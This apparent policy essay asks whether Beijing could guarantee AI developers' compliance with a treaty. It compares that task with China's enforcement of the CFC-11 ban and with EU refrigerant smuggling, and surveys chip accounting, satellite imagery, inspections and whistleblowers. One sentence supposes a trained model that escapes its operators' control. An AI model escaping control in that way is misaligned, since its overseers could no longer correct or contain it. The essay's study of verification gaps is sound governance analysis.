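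The same plan is also meant to ease the burden on developers. New rules would come with transition periods, companies would get help reducing compliance costs, and "regulatory sandboxes" would let them test products with more room for error. At the same briefing, Caijing reported, Wang described how the agency would spread AI through mining, manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. The agency promising stricter standards is therefore also responsible for getting more of the economy to use AI.

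The law could take a long time. The agency had already promised in July to speed it up, according to TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site. Earlier in the year, Qiheng Chen expected no national AI law within the next few years, because Beijing had not decided which problems needed regulating and wanted to see how its competition with the United States developed. Officials expected to finish revising the much narrower regulation on ozone-depleting substances in 2020 but finished more than three years late.

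Standards may come sooner than a law. The existing standard for generative AI is formally voluntary, but companies follow it because they need to pass an assessment before they can launch a product. A standard for training would need its own checkpoint, such as a permit for large training runs, because a company that never launches a product doesn't have to pass that assessment.

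## What carries over from foam factories to AI developers

Frontier AI developers resemble steelworks more than foam workshops because they are few, they need expensive equipment, and Beijing knows who the leading ones are. For now, that makes them easier to control than the firms behind the CFC-11 emissions. But training a model of a given ability takes fewer chips each year, and one forbidden model could do more harm than thousands of tonnes of CFC-11.

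### Seven features compared

| Feature | CFC-11 in foam | Frontier AI | Easier for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | About 3,500 small and medium-sized rigid foam firms, plus hidden chemical plants | Probably dozens at most | AI |
| Visibility | Anonymous workshops and mislabelled drums | Large data centres, though outsiders cannot see what they compute | AI, while training needs large sites |
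| Profit from cheating | Up to a few thousand yuan per tonne | Possibly a lead over every rival | CFC-11 |
| Controllable input | Carbon tetrachloride, from 16 Chinese plants | Advanced chips, mostly from foreign suppliers | CFC-11 |
| Local interest | Tax and jobs from small firms | Investment, prestige and shares in the companies | CFC-11 |
| Priority in Beijing | Low until 2018 | High, for growth as well as control | Unclear |
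| Undoing the harm | Slow, but the gas eventually breaks down | Nobody can recall a published model | CFC-11 |

Sixteen Chinese companies announced AI safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to Singer and Sheehan. That roughly indicates how many developers are near the frontier, though some signatories may be well behind it. Such a list can also go out of date. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances when governments first worried about the ozone hole, but at least some of the illegal CFC-11 came decades later, from hidden plants that negotiators could not have listed.

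The money at stake is much larger in AI. A workshop using 20 tonnes of blowing agent a year might have saved 20,000 yuan by choosing CFC-11. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan in July–September 2026 because it was building AI infrastructure, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). If a treaty made part of that equipment useless, the company might be tempted to keep using it secretly. The highest fine under the Cybersecurity Law is only about one five-thousandth of that quarter's spending. But unlike a foam maker, Alibaba cannot close and reopen in the next county under another name, so it would take a threat to shut it down seriously.

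Beijing has focused far more on AI than it ever did on blowing agents, but mostly to promote its growth. Enforcing the CFC-11 ban cost China's economy very little, whereas a limit on AI capabilities would conflict with national growth plans and with provincial ones such as Liaoning's, which aims for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

### Carbon tetrachloride and chips as control points

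Every maker of CFC-11 needed carbon tetrachloride, and the environment ministry could watch all 16 plants that generated it. Advanced chips depend on even fewer suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, in the worst case, halt production.

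Most of these suppliers are outside mainland China, so foreign governments have more control over them than Beijing does. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. A month earlier, a think tank had estimated that such remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said everyone in China would have less access to advanced computing and the training of Tencent's next models would probably be delayed.

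The restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that Chinese chip designers are turning to domestic suppliers and developing key technologies themselves. If they succeed, Beijing will gain a control point like the carbon tetrachloride plants, and foreign governments will know less about how many chips China has.

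Chips also differ from carbon tetrachloride because they can be reused. CFC-11 production stops soon after the supply of carbon tetrachloride does, but a diverted chip can train one model after another for years. Controls at chip factories therefore don't affect chips already sold, which governments would have to declare or find.

The biggest difference is that chemistry fixes the amount of carbon tetrachloride needed to make a given quantity of CFC-11, while the computing needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce that computing by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents running for several months. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) The table shows how soon a smaller cluster could do the same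 work in the same time. The site descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | Years until it is enough, at 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Tall cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6.3 | 1.7 |

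The range is so wide that a limit based on chips might work for several years or for less than one. Governments could lower the limit as training came to need fewer chips, but each reduction would add sites to watch. They could also restrict the research that reduces the number of chips needed. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a criminal ban would cut this research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

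Published models weaken the control further. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. Unlike CFC-11, which runs out as factories use it, weights can be copied without limit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training. Adapting a model trained on 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore typically take fewer than 1,000 running for the same period, which satellites would probably not detect.

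In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, where the customer sends requests to a model on the developer's computers. That distinction makes sense, because a developer can cut off an API customer. But the Chinese company Z.ai made the weights of its GLM-5.3 model public while the draft was still pending, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and no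 later rule can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

### The arithmetic of a guarantee

A government that guarantees its developers' compliance is promising that all of them will comply. If each of n developers complies with probability p, and each decides independently of the others, the probability that all comply is

P = pⁿ

If each developer independently has a 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 90 per cent for ten developers and 37 per cent for a hundred. For a hundred developers to reach 90 per cent, each would need a 99.9 per cent chance of complying. The chance of full compliance also falls over time. If 99 per cent is each developer's chance for a single year, ten developers have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a violation.

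Developers in one country do not decide independently, however, and the links between them can make full compliance more likely or less. The table keeps each developer's probability at 99 per cent and changes only how their choices are connected:

| How the developers' choices are linked | All 10 comply | All 100 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 90% | 37% |
| Enforcement is strict or lax for everyone | 93% | 81% |
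| They all comply or all cheat | 99% | 99% |
| Never more than one cheats | 90% | 0% |

The second row assumes a 90 per cent chance that Beijing enforces strictly and a 10 per cent chance that it is lax. Each developer complies with a probability of 99.9 per cent under strict enforcement and 90.9 per cent under lax enforcement. A shared regulator makes it more likely that all hundred developers comply, but when enforcement is lax, about nine of them cheat at once. The CFC-11 violations probably clustered in this way, because the shortage of HCFC-141b tempted many foam makers at the same time and they could all see that inspectors rarely came.

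Rivalry has the opposite effect. A steelmaker gains most from extra output when its competitors are cutting theirs, and a developer might gain most from a secret training run when the others have stopped. In the extreme case in the last row, there is always exactly one cheater among the hundred developers, so the group never fully complies even though each developer complies 99 per cent of the time.

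Beijing could reduce the risk of failure by stopping violations before they do harm. If it caught nine in ten in time, the failure rate per developer would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Even with a hundred independent developers, the chance that none of them failed would then be 90 per cent.

The CFC-11 ban could work without full compliance. If 99 per cent of 3,500 foam makers had obeyed it, 35 would have cheated. At an assumed 100 tonnes each, they would have used 3,500 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, of which about 900 to 1,600 would have escaped during production and foaming. That is less than the 3,000-tonne margin of error on the measured increase in eastern China's emissions, so scientists might never have noticed it. It would also hardly have delayed the ozone layer's recovery.

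Damage to the ozone layer grows with each tonne of CFC-11 emitted, so 99 firms that comply make up for one that cheats. This may not hold for AI, because if one developer trains a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or that escapes its operators' control, the other 99 developers' restraint does not reduce the damage.

Not every violation would be that serious, because governments can set a limit well below the level they consider dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed treaties whose bans on training start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations. With a lower limit, developers can exceed it by more before reaching the dangerous level, but the rule also covers more developers, which increases n.

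### Checking without Beijing's consent

The stations that detected the CFC-11 emissions were outside mainland China and did not need Beijing's permission. Even so, scientists did not publish their discovery until about five years after emissions began to rise. Arms control has relied on similar methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up agreements during the Cold War. When the two sides reached agreements in the early 1970s, they verified them with satellites, overflights, seismographs and intelligence.

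A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but it releases nothing that could drift to a neighbouring country and reveal what the computers were doing. Taking five years to detect a violation would also be far too slow, because even at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, the computing needed for a given capability falls about 240-fold in that time. Researchers proposed several substitutes for atmospheric monitoring in 2025 and 2026, most of which involve searching for the equipment or interviewing the people who use it.

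Chip accounting is the closest equivalent to the audits at the carbon tetrachloride plants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without identifying the companies. They expect that further work would still leave about a million chips worldwide unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Their method also excludes consumer graphics cards and would miss chips from any unmonitored factory. Ownership records also don't show how the chips are used.

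**Satellite images**, like the air stations' measurements, need no consent. In one test, a program for finding data centres detected every site in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all the smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents. An image also shows only that a data centre exists, whereas the rise in CFC-11 was much closer to direct evidence of a violation because few other explanations fitted it.

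**On-site checks** could establish what a known data centre is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Inspectors could then compare the results with the developer's declarations and rerun parts of the work. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these tools. The plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would miss most fine-tuning and small experiments.

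Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher helped to write, would require a country to admit them to a suspected site within 24 hours, and other countries could watch the site in the meantime. Operators could not remove 10,000 chips from a watched data centre in a day, though they could delete files in minutes. Governments may also hesitate to use this power. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that members cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one.

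**Whistleblowers and interviews** require no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could set up both in under a year. They could follow the model of the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Informants are more likely to expose large projects. If 200 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With ten people it is under 10 per cent, so this method would often miss a small, loyal team.

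Informants would face particular difficulties in China. Singer and Sheehan mention reports that some DeepSeek employees have surrendered their passports because they have access to information that could count as state secrets. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers, and other proposals would also offer them asylum, but an employee without a passport would struggle to take it up.

Research is the hardest activity to check. Scher cites a finding that developers used less than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher's list of 28 possible checks therefore includes auditors inside AI companies, automated reviews of their code, and sting operations. Compute checks would still catch some of this work, because ideas that succeed in small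 experiments often fail in large models, and researchers need many more chips to test them at that scale.

### Two readings of the record

One can doubt that Beijing is able to vouch for scattered AI developers without accusing it of lying. Beijing apparently believed that CFC-11 was gone, and its first national campaign missed Minghe, a blending company in Zhejiang that was buying hundreds of tonnes of it a year. Even for HFC-23, which comes from about two dozen registered plants, measured emissions stayed far above reported ones.

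AI regulators would start from a weaker position than CFC-11 regulators in some respects. Developers don't have to file models with regulators if they keep them in-house, local governments subsidise the companies they would have to restrain, and AI development doesn't release a telltale gas that can be measured. Another little-known company might follow DeepSeek to the frontier with far fewer chips, starting from a model that someone else has published.

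Those who think Beijing can control the most important AI developers would reply that foam makers are the wrong comparison. Singer and Sheehan report that between 2020 and 2022 the authorities stopped Ant Group's share offering at the last minute, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after its American listing, and devastated a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. More recently, Zhejiang officials have reportedly screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told recruiters not to approach its staff. The authorities have also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. No account of the CFC-11 case describes officials supervising a foam maker this closely.

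Cost also limits the number of developers. Singer and Sheehan think it is not economically viable for every province to train its own frontier model, so local ambitions are more likely to produce applications than rivals to DeepSeek. And CFC-11 emissions fell quickly once Beijing focused on them, even though the foam industry was much more scattered than frontier AI is.

This is good evidence that Beijing can dominate a company it has noticed. Ant, Didi and DeepSeek were all famous when officials moved against them or began to supervise them, so these cases are little evidence that it could find an unknown developer. The argument that Beijing can control AI developers is therefore strongest while a violation takes tens of thousands of chips, and weakens as that number falls.

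There is no sign that Beijing wanted foam makers to use CFC-11, but if it does control its AI developers tightly, a secret AI project would probably have its approval. Scher lists covert government projects first among the threats that verification has to address. Better domestic enforcement would not stop them, so other countries would need their own means of checking.

### Illegal refrigerants in the European Union

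One-party rule could explain the CFC-11 violations, since officials answer to their superiors and few independent groups can expose violations. One way to test this explanation is to look at the European Union, which has to cut its use of HFCs under the same treaty but has independent courts, a free press and active environmental groups.

Cooling Post reports that the amount of HFCs legally placed on the EU market in 2025 was 2 per cent below the maximum, so on paper the EU is complying. But the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) describes a large illegal trade. In 2022 the European industry estimated that illegal gas could make up as much as 30 per cent of the market. If illegal gas made up 30 per cent of the market in 2025, Europeans would have bought about 40 per cent more HFCs than the limit allowed.

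The estimate comes from companies that lose sales to smugglers, so it may be too high. The regional government of Hessen in Germany, which had less at stake, surveyed car repair shops in 2019 and found that about 25 per cent of one common refrigerant was illegal. Of the shops that replied, 68 per cent did not know whether a quota covered the gas they had bought. Those shops were in much the same position as a small Chinese foam maker buying ready-mixed white agent.

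Here too, the incentive is to save money. The EU gives importers quotas that shrink over time, and prices have risen about tenfold since the cuts began. Service companies pay around €80 a kilogram for new R404A, a refrigerant for cold stores and supermarkets, while suspected illegal traders in Italy offered it to the agency's investigators for an average of €38, a saving of €42,000 a tonne. Chinese foam makers probably saved less than €1,000 a tonne by using CFC-11 in place of HCFC-141b, and that was enough to lead to a large violation.

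Smugglers often bring the gas in through countries with weaker customs checks, such as Bulgaria and Romania, and sell it across the EU. Importers must show at the border that they have a quota, but EU law does not require anyone further down the supply chain to prove that the gas was legal. A representative of one Italian importer told undercover investigators that its group's quota covered about 3,200 cylinders a year and that it sold 6,000 to 7,000. He called the quotas "impossible to control". The company rejects the investigators' account.

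European authorities seized about 670 tonnes of HFCs in 2024, up from 250 tonnes the year before. The EU's current quota would allow roughly 20,600 tonnes if all of it went to R410A, a common refrigerant, so the seizures equal only about 3 per cent of the legal supply. As with China's CFC-11 raids, it is hard to tell whether larger seizures mean more crime or better policing.

The EU also has trouble getting its members to carry out central rules. Since March 2025, member countries have had to connect their customs systems to one that checks an importer's remaining quota in real time. By February 2026, Belgium may have been the only one to do so for these gases.

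The European and Chinese cases show that weak enforcement is not limited to party-states. In both places the legal product became scarce, the illegal one looked the same, and officials checked only part of the supply chain. The cases differ in that Europe's problem is mainly smuggling, while China's was illegal production of a gas that the treaty had banned outright.

The main difference is who exposed the problem. European companies, charities, police forces and a regional government have published evidence of the illegal trade. In China, it was mainly foreigners who exposed the CFC-11 emissions. Informants and journalists would probably help less with enforcing an AI treaty in China than in Europe, so enforcement there would have to rely more on equipment and inspectors.

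Europe's experience also suggests how to design chip accounting. A register that recorded only the first sale of each chip would have the same gap as the HFC quotas. Since 2021, Germany has required HFC sellers to pass on proof of quota at every stage, and a chip register would similarly have to track every resale and rental.
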